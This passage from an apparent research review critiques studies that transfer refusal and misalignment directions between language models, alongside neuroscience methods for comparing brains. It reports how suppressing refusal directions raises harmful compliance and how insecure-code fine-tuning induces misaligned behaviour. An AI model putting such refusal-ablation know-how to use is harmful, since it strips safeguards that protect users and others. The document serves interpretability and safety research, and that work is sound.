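Directions for unrelated behaviours can affect refusal too. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering vectors for a range of behaviours changed attack success on plain harmful prompts, usually by less than 15 points. Some raised it by more than 30 points on jailbreak prompts. An effect on refusal is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents refusal.

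Incoherent text can also be scored as a successful attack. In one transfer from Falcon-Mamba to Mistral-7B, the judge scored 92.5% of attacks as successful, but only 3.0% of the responses were coherent. Bosco and Srinivasan rightly discarded this result.

A specificity control should therefore be the same size as the real intervention and act at the same place, and researchers should report coherence for both. Ablating a random direction is a weak control, because activations have so small a component along it that removing it rarely changes anything. Ablating a direction along which activations vary about as much as along the real one, such as a direction for another concept, is a harder test. If researchers instead subtract the same multiple of each unit-length direction, the sizes match automatically.

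### Refusal carried from transformers to other architectures

Bosco and Srinivasan transferred harm probes and refusal directions from two transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to models with different architectures. The targets included Falcon-Mamba, the recurrent RWKV-6, and Zamba2-7B, which combines Mamba blocks with attention.

They first tested whether the harm probe still worked after a rotation. They held out each of eight categories of harmful prompt in turn and fitted the rotation and the probes on the other seven. In Falcon-Mamba, the native probe and the probe transported from Llama both had an average AUROC of 0.95, and their scores had a correlation of 0.99 across categories. Even on discrimination, the hardest category, the two differed by only 0.03.

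Bosco and Srinivasan argue that this agreement rules out a map that merely recovers the target's own refusal axis, because such a map would carry no information about which categories are hard. But both probes score the same Falcon-Mamba activations. If the map turned Llama's probe into a copy of Falcon-Mamba's own, the two probes would make the same mistakes in every category, which is the pattern Bosco and Srinivasan found.

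Their mismatched-pair control seems to offer better evidence. With a rotation fitted on mismatched prompts, the transported probe scored only 0.33 in Falcon-Mamba, and similar controls scored 0.43 in RWKV-6 and 0.52 in Zamba2. However, they do not mention keeping harmful prompts paired with other harmful prompts, and they probably didn't, judging by the scores. Shuffling within each class would have left the harm contrast in the fitting data, so the probe would probably have stayed well above 0.5. The control therefore shows that the map depends on matching classes, but it may not depend on matching individual prompts.

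For the causal test, they suppressed the transported direction while the model answered plain harmful prompts, most of which it normally refuses. The table gives attack success:

| Target | Source | No intervention | Transported direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6 | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
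| Zamba2, Mamba blocks | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention blocks | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The Falcon-Mamba result is strong because the random direction had no visible effect and every response in the transported condition was coherent. Zamba2's Mamba blocks also show a wide gap between the transported and random directions, but only at suitable intervention strengths. The first intervention was too strong. Attack success was 100.0% with the transported direction and 85.0% with the random one, and many responses were incoherent. At a weaker setting, all responses were coherent, and the rates were 60.0% and 5.0%.

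In RWKV-6, the random direction produced more than half of the increase, 29.3 points out of 51.7. The gap between the two directions depends on the scoring method. Under a simple check for refusal phrases, attack success was 28.3% for the transported direction and 0.7% for the random one. Two human raters judged 60.7% of 28 responses harmful with the transported direction, and 5.9% of 17 with the random one. The human labels suggest that the judge overstated the random direction's effect, but the samples are small.

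Bosco and Srinivasan rightly call the result at Zamba2's attention blocks indecisive, but they base this on overlapping confidence intervals, which is a crude test. If the 180 responses in each condition were independent, the difference would be 7.8 ± 6.9 points, which excludes zero. The better reason is that those responses involve only three random directions, too few for a p-value below 0.25.

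The ablation results are also weaker evidence for a shared direction than they seem. After the rotation, Llama's direction had a cosine of 0.998 with Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction and 1.00 with RWKV-6's, so suppressing it was bound to have nearly the same effect as suppressing the native direction. When Bosco and Srinivasan scaled the activations differently before fitting, the cosines in Falcon-Mamba were only 0.68 for Llama and 0.35 for Mistral, and attack success hardly changed.

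The experiment shows that the native direction controls refusal in these models. Whether the transformers share that direction depends on how the map produced such a close match. Bosco and Srinivasan fitted their maps on at most 250 harmful and harmless prompts, so the fitting could have aligned two unrelated harm directions, although they maintain that a rotation cannot do this.

Bosco and Srinivasan's own checks suggest that something like this happened with their more flexible ridge maps. Random source directions sent through these maps had cosines of up to 0.515 with the target's refusal direction, compared with about 0.016 expected by chance. They therefore removed the refusal component from each random control. The corrected control fairly tests whether the target responds to its refusal direction in particular, but it no longer tests whether the source's refusal direction was necessary,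 because a random source direction might have worked too. They note that the uncorrected control had made the effect look non-specific in the transfer from Falcon-Mamba to Mistral.

They also amplified the transported direction in Falcon-Mamba, which lowered attack success on jailbreak prompts from 97.0% to 28.5%. The corrected random direction did not have this effect. Simple damage to the model would not easily explain why one test produced more harmful answers and the other more refusals. However, these responses were limited to 64 tokens. When they amplified the native direction and let the model write 256 tokens, only 10.5% of its responses to one type of jailbreak were coherent.

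Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, have a better design for testing whether a direction is shared. They studied unsafe tool calls, which a model may make even while its text refuses the request. They fitted their maps only on harmless inputs and used separate scenarios to estimate the direction, choose its strength and measure its effect. They also compared the transported direction with a native one estimated in the receiving model. They report successful transfer to models of up to 70 billion parameters, but each transfer is from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family, so these results do not test whether the direction is shared between families.

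### Testing "as good as the native direction"

Bosco and Srinivasan write that removing the transported direction raises attack success as much as removing the native one. In Falcon-Mamba, attack success was 44.0% after removing the direction transported by rotation and 41.5% after removing the native direction. A non-significant difference would not show that the two are equally effective, because a small enough study will fail to detect almost any difference.

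A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an existing one. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses a margin m, the largest shortfall that would still count as good enough. With transported rate p₁ and native rate p₂, each measured on n prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is approximately

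(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

The transported direction is non-inferior if the whole interval lies above −m. Bosco and Srinivasan used 200 prompts per condition, which gives these results:

| Transfer | Native | Transported | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Falcon-Mamba, rotation | 41.5% | 44.0% | +2.5 (−7.2 to +12.2) |
| Llama to Falcon-Mamba, ridge | 41.5% | 36.5% | −5.0 (−14.5 to +4.5) |
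| Llama to Falcon3-Mamba, ridge | 42.0% | 25.5% | −16.5 (−25.6 to −7.4) |
| Falcon3-Mamba to Llama, ridge | 51.5% | 55.5% | +4.0 (−5.8 to +13.8) |
| Falcon-Mamba to Mistral, ridge | 50.0% | 60.0% | +10.0 (+0.3 to +19.7) |
| Falcon-Mamba to Llama, ridge | 50.5% | 79.0% | +28.5 (+19.6 to +37.4) |

The rotation into Falcon-Mamba passes with a margin of 10 points but not with a margin of 5. The ridge transfer into the same model fails even at 10 points, although its difference from the native direction is not significant. In Falcon3-Mamba, a second state-space model, the whole interval is below zero, so the transported direction is clearly worse than the native one.

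Researchers can set the margin by deciding how much of the native effect the transported direction must reproduce. In Falcon-Mamba, the native direction exceeded the random control by 32.5 points. Requiring three-quarters of that effect gives a margin of 8.1 points, and the rotation passes but the ridge map fails. Requiring half gives a margin of 16.3 points, and both pass. Because the margin can change which maps pass, researchers should fix it before they see the results.

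Two hundred prompts per condition are too few for a strict test. If both directions truly had a rate of 42%, a study of this size would have only about a 53% chance of passing with a 10-point margin. An 80% chance would require about 380 prompts per condition with that margin, or about 1,530 with a 5-point margin.

Running both interventions on the same prompts can reduce these numbers considerably. Suppose only the transported direction changes the outcome on 15 of 200 prompts, and only the native direction does on 10. The difference is again 2.5 points, but the paired interval is only plus or minus 4.9 points, so the transported direction passes even with a 5-point margin. Calculating this interval requires the result for each prompt, not just the two overall rates.

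Non-inferiority also puts no limit on how much stronger the transported direction can be. The direction from Falcon-Mamba raised attack success in Llama by 28.5 points more than Llama's own did. This easily passes a non-inferiority test, but such a large difference suggests the two interventions are not doing quite the same thing. A claim of equivalence requires the whole interval for the difference to lie between −m and +m.

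These intervals account only for variation in the choice of prompts. Re-estimating the direction, refitting the map or using another pair of models could change the result by more than the intervals suggest.

### Misalignment carried between four small models

In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Abdul Rafay Syed fine-tuned one small chat model from each of four families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral) on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then started putting code in answers to unrelated questions. Syed used a regex, a text-matching rule, to count these answers on 115 prompts, and found 4 for each original model and between 43 and 76 for each fine-tuned one.

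For each model, Syed subtracted the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's at the final layer. The resulting direction distinguished the two versions' activations with 99.6% accuracy. As a control, Syed fine-tuned Qwen in the same way on secure code, and accuracy fell to chance (50.0%). This suggests that the direction reflects the insecure content rather than fine-tuning in general.

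The effect size for secure code was 0.0, which is surprisingly low because fine-tuning on thousands of examples would normally shift a model's average activation at least a little. The same result would appear if the fine-tuned weights had failed to load, so checking that the model's outputs had changed would make the control more convincing.

Syed then subtracted each direction from the fine-tuned models' activations and compared the effect with three controls of equal size: a random direction, one perpendicular to the real direction, and one from the wrong layer or wrong source model. A direction counted as specific only if each control achieved less than half of its reduction. The counts are out of 115:

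| Direction and target | Before | After | Random | Perpendicular | Wrong layer or source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own | 70 | 32 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Llama's own | 83 | 32 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Ministral's own | 55 | 17 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Gemma's own | 49 | 28 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Gemma to Qwen | 70 | 27 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Qwen to Llama | 79 | 33 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
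| Gemma to Llama | 79 | 56 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Ministral to Llama | 82 | 69 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Qwen to Ministral | 55 | 30 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Gemma to Ministral | 55 | 35 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Three of the four native directions passed every control. Gemma's failed against one random direction but passed against three others, so the result can depend on which random direction is drawn. Six of the 12 transfers between models reduced the count noticeably, but none was specific. The other six barely changed the count, even when the direction was readable. Ministral's direction, for example, identified Qwen's misaligned activations with 85% accuracy but changed the count by only one.

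Syed concludes that transported directions do affect behaviour, but probably by disturbing the target model rather than by acting on a shared representation of misalignment. The direction transferred from Gemma to Qwen reduced the count by 43, compared with 38 for Qwen's own direction, so it would pass a non-inferiority test with a 10-point margin. But a random direction achieved at least half of that reduction, so passing the test would not be enough to show that the models share a representation.

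Something specific may still have transferred despite these failures, because Syed reports only whether each control passed. A random direction that produced 55% of the effect would be reported the same way as one that produced 100%. The smallest transfer, from Ministral to Llama, is also doubtful because it lowered the count by 13, while repeating the test without any intervention changed Llama's count by up to 11.

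The size of the transported vectors may also explain much of the result. At the same layer of Qwen, a random vector matched to the native direction changed the count by at most 2, while one matched to Gemma's transported direction lowered it by at least 22. Either the transported vector was much larger or the map gave the random vectors unusual influence. Rescaling the transported vectors to the native size would have been a simple way to tell which, but Syed did not do this.

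The location of the intervention makes non-specific effects more likely. Syed changed the activation of the last prompt token at the final layer. No later layer can pass this change to other tokens, so it affects the response only through the choice of the first token. If that token would normally open a block of code, any change large enough to replace it could turn the answer into ordinary prose.

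### What could explain the opposite results

Random damage to a model is more likely to produce the outcome Syed measured than the one Bosco and Srinivasan measured in their ablation tests. Syed counted a response as improved if it no longer contained code, which can happen in many ways when a model is disturbed. Syed required coherent output but gives no coherence rates. For Bosco and Srinivasan, success meant that the model gave harmful help it would normally refuse, though their judge sometimes rated safe or incoherent responses as harmful.

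Studies set different standards for specificity. Bosco and Srinivasan looked for a clear gap between the effects of the transported and random directions, while Syed required the controls to have less than half the transported direction's effect. By Syed's rule, RWKV-6 would fail on the judge's scores, because the random direction produced 57% as large an increase as the transported one. Zamba2's attention blocks would pass because the random direction had no effect there, even though the evidence for them is weaker. A study should report both the ratio and the difference between the two effects, with uncertainty intervals.

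Bosco and Srinivasan had an advantage over Syed because they fitted their maps on the harm contrast, and the maps recovered the target's own refusal direction almost exactly. Syed reports no cosines between transported and native directions, so Syed's maps may have missed the targets' misalignment directions. Maps fitted on 115 prompts would have had little chance of finding these directions, since activations in Gemma 2 2B alone have 2,304 coordinates. Syed also used the same prompts to estimate the directions and measure their effects, so the study has no held-out test of the transfer.

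The behaviours may explain some of the difference. Developers train most chat models to refuse similar requests, and the models could build on what they learned about harm in pretraining. Syed's models were only briefly fine-tuned on insecure code, which may have changed each of them differently. They were also smaller, with 1 to 3 billion parameters instead of about 7 to 8 billion.

The two studies' results probably differ because they mostly measured different things. Bosco and Srinivasan showed that the target's refusal direction has a specific effect once a map recovers it. Syed showed that large pushes from poorly constrained maps can suppress a behaviour without being specific to it. Both findings can be true whether or not the models share a direction.

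## What has neuroscience learned from comparing brains across animals and species?

Neuroscientists compared systems without common axes long before language models existed. No two brains have the same neurons, or even the same number of them, so a neuron in one animal has no exact counterpart in another. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came from attempts to work around this problem, and neuroscientists have since learned much about what a match between two brains does and does not establish.

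### The same 92 images in monkeys and humans

Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, showed two monkeys and four people the same 92 colour photographs, which included faces, bodies, plants and man-made objects. They compared the two species' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing that represents whole objects. In the monkeys, electrodes recorded 674 cells, one at a time. In the humans, fMRI measured blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing tens of thousands of neurons. The researchers used the 316 voxels in each person that responded most strongly to images in separate scans.

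Within each species, they calculated how much the response patterns differed for each of the 4,186 pairs of images. They then correlated the monkey differences with the human differences, as in any RSA, and obtained 0.49. To test this against chance, they shuffled the image labels 10,000 times and recalculated the correlation each time. The p-value was below 0.0001, so none of the shuffled correlations can have reached 0.49.

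Both species separated animate from inanimate things, and grouped faces and bodies within the animate ones. These broad divisions could have produced the whole correlation, just as a shared division between harmful and harmless prompts can make two unrelated detectors look alike. Kriegeskorte and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis within categories:

| Images compared | Correlation between species |
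|---|---|
| All 92 | 0.49 |
| Animate | 0.51 |
| Inanimate | 0.20 |
| Humans (faces and bodies) | 0.66 |
| Faces (human and animal) | 0.31 |
| Human faces only | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Animal faces only | 0.12 (not significant) |

The match extends below the broadest division but weakens at the finest level. The 0.31 correlation for faces may come mostly from the difference between human and animal faces, since neither group alone shows a clear match. But each group had only 12 images, so the test could easily have missed a modest correlation. Alternatively, each species may represent its own faces in a special way. Human IT did distinguish human faces more sharply than monkey IT did, but the reverse effect for monkey and ape faces was not significant.

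The control region was early visual cortex in the same people. Pairs of images that crossed the animate–inanimate boundary were 36 percentile points more dissimilar than other pairs in IT, but only 2 to 7 points more dissimilar in early visual cortex. Yet the dissimilarities in the two regions had a correlation of 0.38, also with a p-value below 0.0001. A significant correlation therefore does not show that two regions are counterparts, because IT also correlates significantly with a different region of the same brain. The size of this correlation is hard to compare with the one between species, because the two human regions were measured in the same scans, while the two species were measured with different methods.

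Kriegeskorte and colleagues also tried to reproduce the result with simple models of the images, including pixel colours, silhouettes, a model of the first visual area, and HMAX, which detects moderately complex shapes. They inspected the models' matrices and cluster trees and found that none produced the category clusters. They acknowledged that nobody can rule out every low-level explanation, because there are infinitely many models to try.

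A strength of the study is that its cells and voxels were not chosen to maximise the match, whereas Kim and Han chose their layers to do so.

Brains can also match closely at one stage of processing and differ at later stages. Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, asked 16 people to arrange the same images by similarity. Human IT resembled monkey IT more than it resembled these judgments, which put extra weight on whether a thing was human and whether it was man-made.

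Mur and colleagues established this by resampling the images, so the result should hold for new images of the same kinds, but not necessarily for new monkeys. They had only two monkeys, so they could not run their usual randomisation test when comparing how strongly each species emphasised each category.

### Category or shape?

Any representation that monkey and human IT share might capture what things are or only how they look. In *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure of Visual Object Representations*, Baldassi, Alemi-Neissi and colleagues (2013) recorded 94 IT neurons in two monkeys that viewed 213 grayscale images. They grouped the images by meaning (such as birds or tools), by shape (using a computer model of object recognition), and by simpler visual properties such as brightness and area.

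When Baldassi and colleagues split the images into two main clusters based on the neural responses, the clusters did not separate animate from inanimate images, as about 40% of the images in each were animate. The clusters differed much more in area, with large objects making up more than 60% of one and only about 20% of the other. Faces did cluster together, but within a larger group of round things that included a cup, a ball and a sea urchin.

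Most of the objects came in near-identical pairs, such as two hats or two accordions. These pairs cause the same trouble as paraphrases in a permutation test. Two similar hats produce similar responses for visual reasons, but they also belong to the same semantic category, so they make the category look well represented. Baldassi and colleagues therefore calculated significance twice, once by shuffling single images and once by keeping similar images together. They also trained classifiers on "pruned" categories, in which no two members of a semantic category looked alike and no two members of a visual category shared a meaning. The table gives the number of categories that the neurons represented significantly:

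| Basis of category | Number tested | Shuffling single images | Keeping similar images together | Classifier on pruned categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 11 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Shape | 15 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Simple visual properties | 8 | 4 | 1 | 6 |

The two shuffling columns include a correction for multiple tests, but the classifier column doesn't. With that correction, only the classifier for round objects remained significant.

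The stricter shuffle removed most of the semantic categories and most of the visual ones. The proportions that remained, 1 in 11, 2 in 15 and 1 in 8, hardly favour shape over meaning. The better evidence for shape is that semantic clusters often sat inside larger visual ones, as faces did. Four-limbed animals were the main exception, but even their cluster included grand pianos and cars.

Baldassi and colleagues suggest several reasons their results differ from those of Kriegeskorte and colleagues. The earlier photographs were in colour, and the pinkish-brown of skin and fur could have made animate images cluster together. The earlier recordings also covered more of IT, probably including patches rich in face-selective cells, which the later study largely missed. Baldassi and colleagues conclude that only a reanalysis of the earlier data or new recordings with grayscale versions of the same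 images could settle the matter.

Baldassi and colleagues recorded no human brains, so none of this undermines the correlation of 0.49, but it does undermine the label attached to it. Researchers can disagree about what a match between two species represents even when the match is highly significant.

Later work suggests that the answer depends partly on the images used. *Mapping object space dimensions* (Kidder, Quek and Grootswagers, 2025) describes a study that reported macaque IT to be organised by animacy and aspect ratio (how stubby or spiky an object is). The faces in its images were all stubby and the bodies mostly spiky, which confounded shape with category. A human fMRI study that separated shape from category found strong effects of category and animacy but little effect of aspect ratio.

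Kidder and colleagues showed 20 people the images from that human study, along with silhouettes of the same objects, and recorded electrical activity from the scalp, which reveals much faster changes than fMRI. With the full images, category and animacy dominated, while information about aspect ratio appeared earlier and faded sooner. With the silhouettes, aspect ratio became the strongest dimension in the same people.

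A refusal dataset can mislead in the same way, and pruning would be a useful check. Researchers could build one set of harmful prompts that share no topic, template or alarming vocabulary. They could build a second set that shares alarming vocabulary but mixes harmful and harmless requests. If two models' directions match on the second contrast as well as on the first, it would be premature to call the match "harm".

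### Choosing the map by aligning animals first

Neuroscientists also disagree about how flexible a map between two brains should be. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose setting the flexibility by comparing animals with each other. They define the Inter-Animal Transform Class as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between animals of one population as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of the other. For example, matching each neuron to a single partner is stricter than linear regression because every one-to-one matching is also a linear map. To judge whether an artificial network resembles a mouse brain, a researcher would then use only the kinds of map needed to predict one mouse's responses from another's.

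Accuracy alone would favour the most flexible map, so Thobani and colleagues also measure specificity, which is whether a map aligns an area with the same area in other animals better than with different areas. They use the silhouette score

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average dissimilarity between an area's responses and those of the same area in other subjects, and b is the average dissimilarity to other areas. The score is close to 1 if the same areas match far better than different ones, and 0 if they match equally well.

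Some invented numbers show why specificity can suffer at both extremes:

| Map | Same area, a | Different areas, b | Silhouette, s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Somewhat too strict | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Suitable | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Too flexible | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.44 |

A map between brains must be flexible enough to align the areas that correspond, or everything will look different. But if it is so flexible that it also aligns areas that don't correspond, everything will look alike.

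Thobani and colleagues first tried this on simulated animals, copies of one image network trained from different random seeds. Each unit in the network adds up its inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear activation function. The summed inputs of two copies were close to linearly related at every layer, but the outputs were only moderately so. They therefore designed a map, the Zippering Transform, that undoes the activation function, applies a linear map and reapplies the activation function. It predicted outputs much better than ridge regression.

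The Zippering Transform's accuracy was probably close to the best possible, because a seven-layer neural network trained on a million examples was not substantially more accurate. The network was less specific, because it also aligned layers that did not correspond. Soft matching, a strict method that pairs individual units, was less accurate and less specific than ridge regression. It even rated layers 2 and 3 as more different than layers 2 and 4.

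The results in real animals were similar but less complete. In recordings from six visual areas of 31 mice that viewed 118 stimuli, soft matching was again the least accurate, ridge regression did better, and an approximate Zippering Transform did best. In human fMRI responses to 1,000 images across seven areas, ridge regression had the best accuracy and specificity. The Zippering Transform may not have improved on it because each voxel averages over too many neurons for the activation function's effect to be detectable. There were also too few images to train the seven-layer network. All three populations therefore provide evidence against very strict maps, but the evidence that too much flexibility reduces specificity comes mainly from the simulation.

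Since any two animals in a population can be mapped onto each other, Thobani and colleagues also require maps in both directions. Researchers usually predict brain responses from a model. A model with many features that the brain lacks can do well on this test, because the map can leave those features out. Predicting the model's responses from the brain reveals them. In the human data, linear maps from model to brain barely separated the candidate models, but maps from brain to model separated them clearly.

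### Calibrating maps on repeated training runs

Language models offer an obvious counterpart to animals of one species, namely repeated training runs of one design. The procedure would be:

1. Record activations from several runs on general text that leaves out the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts.
2. Fit maps of increasing flexibility between the runs, such as a rotation, ridge regression and a small neural network.
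3. Keep the strictest kind of map that predicts new activations about as well as the more flexible kinds and still matches each layer to its counterpart.
4. Use only that kind of map between models of different design, in both directions, to compare their harm directions.

This would settle some disputes that otherwise depend on the analyst's taste. In the earlier two-dimensional example, whether models C and D share a harm direction depends on whether the map may stretch axes. If repeated runs of one design need only a rotation, then C and D do not share a direction as closely as those runs do. If repeated runs also need stretching, the low cosine between C and D after rotation is much weaker evidence against a shared direction.

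The ten runs at each size in *PolyPythias* would be enough to start. McCann's results tentatively suggest that a rotation may be adequate for Pythia-70m. The Zippering Transform is probably unnecessary in the residual stream, because each layer adds its output to the stream without passing the sum through an activation function. It may well matter for neurons inside a layer.

The silhouette could be changed to compare concepts, because accuracy over the whole activation space provides little evidence about a weak harm direction, for the same reason that CKA does. Then *a* would be the mismatch between two models' directions for harm, and *b* would be the mismatch between harm in one model and other concepts in the other. If the mismatch is 1 minus the aligned cosine, and the cosines are 0.8 for harm with harm and 0.5 for harm with other concepts, the silhouette is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.5, or 0.6.

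Thobani and colleagues warn that different random seeds may not produce the kind of variation that exists between animals. They may also not produce the kind that exists between models from different developers, which also differ in data, width and safety training. A direction that fails to match under the calibrated map may still be linearly readable in both models. The failure would show only that the two designs are less alike than two runs of one design.

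### The same output from different internal organisation

Populations of neurons can match in everything a decoder reads from them while the individual neurons do different jobs. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* demonstrates this with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. An extra penalty during training pushed the units in some networks to specialise, each in one digit, while accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. The study compared ordinary networks with each other, and then specialised networks with ordinary ones, using 20 random seeds:

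| Measure | Ordinary with ordinary | Specialised with ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of unit organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The last measure treats each unit as a point, located by its responses to all the stimuli, and compares the shapes of the two clouds of points. Its score fell by almost half, while none of the three standard scores changed significantly. The two kinds of network also differed in accuracy on heavily blurred digits, at 31.8% for the ordinary networks and 28.2% for the specialised ones. That difference is small, and the training penalty could have caused it in some way unrelated to how the units are organised.

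In recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, a well-chosen 5% of the neurons was enough to bring the standard scores close to their maximum. For RSA and CKA, a random sample did nearly as well. We can therefore infer little from a high score about what the other neurons are doing.

This critique is weaker for a direction in the residual stream. Rotating a population's activity can turn specialists into generalists without changing any dot products, so a score that ignores rotation can't detect the difference. Ignoring rotation is the right choice in the residual stream, where the axes are largely arbitrary. The critique applies fully to claims about mechanism, because two models might have matching refusal directions but compute them with different attention heads and neurons. A jailbreak or a round of fine-tuning that disrupts refusal in one model might then leave it intact in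 the other.

Studies of movement have tested the converse, whether animals that behave alike also have similar neural activity. In *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023) recorded from the motor cortex of three monkeys trained to reach for one of eight targets. They reduced the activity in each session to ten principal components, then aligned pairs of sessions from different monkeys with canonical correlation analysis. This method finds linear combinations of the two sets of signals that correlate most strongly with each other.

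They reported each correlation alongside a ceiling and a floor. They calculated the ceiling by aligning two sets of trials from the same monkey in the same session. For the floor, they aligned randomly chosen time windows with the targets shuffled, and as a further check they used artificial data with the same covariances as the real recordings. Correlations between monkeys were nearly as high as the ceiling and far above the floor. A decoder trained on one monkey's aligned activity also predicted another monkey's hand movements almost as well as a decoder trained on that second monkey. This held when they used separate trials to fit the alignment, train the decoder and test it.

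Safaie and colleagues paired trials by target, which built the correspondence between movements into the alignment, much as fitting a map on harmful and harmless prompts builds in the correspondence between classes. Testing on separate trials would not reveal this, because those trials use the same eight targets. The researchers therefore fitted a second alignment on activity averaged over time, which keeps the arrangement of the targets but discards how activity unfolds during a reach. The correlations were much lower, so the arrangement of the targets does not explain the result. The activity still matched in a freer task with up to 29 kinds of reach. Fitting the alignment on some targets and testing it on others would be a stronger check.

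Results from four mice were weaker, apparently because the mice moved less consistently. Brain activity matched better between different monkeys doing the same task than within one monkey doing two related tasks.

Safaie and colleagues tested whether similar behaviour guarantees similar activity. They trained artificial networks to make the monkeys' reaches, and penalised some of them for having activity that correlated with an ordinary network's. The penalised networks moved just as accurately, but their activity matched much less well. This shows that different internal solutions can produce the same behaviour. It doesn't show how often ordinary training finds such solutions, because the penalty pushed the networks towards different activity.

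### Where models differ from brains

Researchers can record every unit of a language model on every prompt, while Kriegeskorte and colleagues had data from 674 cells and a few hundred voxels. Repeating a prompt also produces the same activations, apart from small numerical differences, whereas a neuron's response to the same stimulus varies from trial to trial. Differences in this noise can look like differences between species. *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (2026) compared artificial networks with macaque and human brains. In early visual areas, the alignment scores were 0.15 to 0.30 for macaques and 0.01 to 0.08 for humans, which fits the cleaner signal from the electrodes used in macaques. In language models, the noise in a direction comes mainly from the choice of prompts.

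Researchers can also retrain and alter language models. They can ablate the transported direction, compare the result with any number of controls, and repeat the test on a new training run. None of the animal experiments above changed the brain activity they measured, so they show at most that a decoder transfers from one animal to another. Cross-species studies therefore offer little guidance on how to judge interventions on models, and standards for these have to come from elsewhere.

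It is hard to give two brains, or two language models, the same input. *Cross-Species RSA* had to use photographs of objects for humans and textures for some macaque areas, so it needed a separate analysis to check whether the images explained the differences. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* used 700 images that both species had seen, and found good alignment in early and higher visual areas. But the scenes came from human surroundings, and may have meant something different to monkeys raised in a laboratory. Language models can all be given the same sentence, but they split it into different tokens, and each chat model wraps it in its own template. The "last token of the prompt" may therefore be a word in one model and a formatting marker in another.

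Monkeys and humans inherited their visual systems from a common ancestor, which may explain some of their similarities. Artificial vision models have no such ancestor, but *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* found that, among 162 models, those with more widely shared dimensions also better predicted responses in macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex (r = 0.74). This suggests that some dimensions recur because of how the visible world is organised. A harm direction could similarly recur across language models because people write about harm in similar ways.

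Neuroscience's largest advantage over comparisons between language models is anatomy. Kriegeskorte and colleagues could decide in advance to compare the inferior temporal cortex of humans and monkeys because anatomists had already identified the region in both species. No comparable atlas maps the layers of Llama to those of Qwen, so researchers have to search over layers.

Even anatomical names are an imperfect guide to which brain areas correspond across species. In *Translating functional brain activity between humans and monkeys*, Braunlich, Duyck and colleagues (2026) used fMRI to scan both species viewing the same films and images, so the measurement method did not differ. The order of visual areas was broadly the same, but higher macaque areas shared more information with lower human areas, especially during films. Matching model layers by relative depth could fail in the same way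 if one model completes a processing step earlier than another. Layer numbers can serve as labels for a silhouette score only when the runs share a design. Across designs, concepts are more practical labels because a researcher can choose them before looking at either model.

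## How many models are needed, and do related models count separately?

A universality claim is about models, so testing more prompts can't make up for testing only a few models. For example, Anthropic reported that on 4 of 328 held-out prompts, Claude 2 gave a response rated more harmful than a fixed refusal. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for this rate. The interval is narrow enough to be useful, but it applies only to Claude 2.

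### Prompts cannot replace models

Neuroscientists face the same problem with animals. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recorded hundreds of cells from only two monkeys. *What to do if N is two?* (2021) explains that pooling neurons from a few animals, which statisticians call a fixed-effect analysis, supports conclusions about the neurons of those animals, not about animals in general. A random-effects analysis treats the animals as a sample from a population and includes the variation between them.

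*Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) explains that if the true effect varies between subjects, a fixed-effect analysis underestimates the variance and gives p-values that are too low. A random-effects analysis is the better default because it has little downside even when the effect doesn't vary.

For a score averaged over k models and n prompts, the variance is

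V = M/k + P/n + I/(kn)

Here M is the variance between models and P the variance between prompts. I covers noise and any tendency of particular models to respond differently to particular prompts. Suppose the three terms are 4, 1 and 1, for a total of 6. Using ten times as many prompts would reduce the total to 4.2, and adding even more prompts could never bring it below 4. Doubling the number of models instead would reduce it to 3.5.

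Comparing models in pairs makes a sample look larger than it is. Five models form ten pairs, but each model appears in four of them, so one unusual model affects four scores. Kim and Han compared behavioural directions in five models through shared anchor prompts. Their mean cosines for the ten pairs average 0.55. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be 0.10 and the 95% interval 0.33 to 0.78. Leaving out each model in turn and recalculating the average, a method called the jackknife, gives a standard error of 0.24. With only five models, the interval then runs from about −0.12 to above 1, so we can infer almost nothing about the average in a wider population of models.

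### What five or ten successes establish

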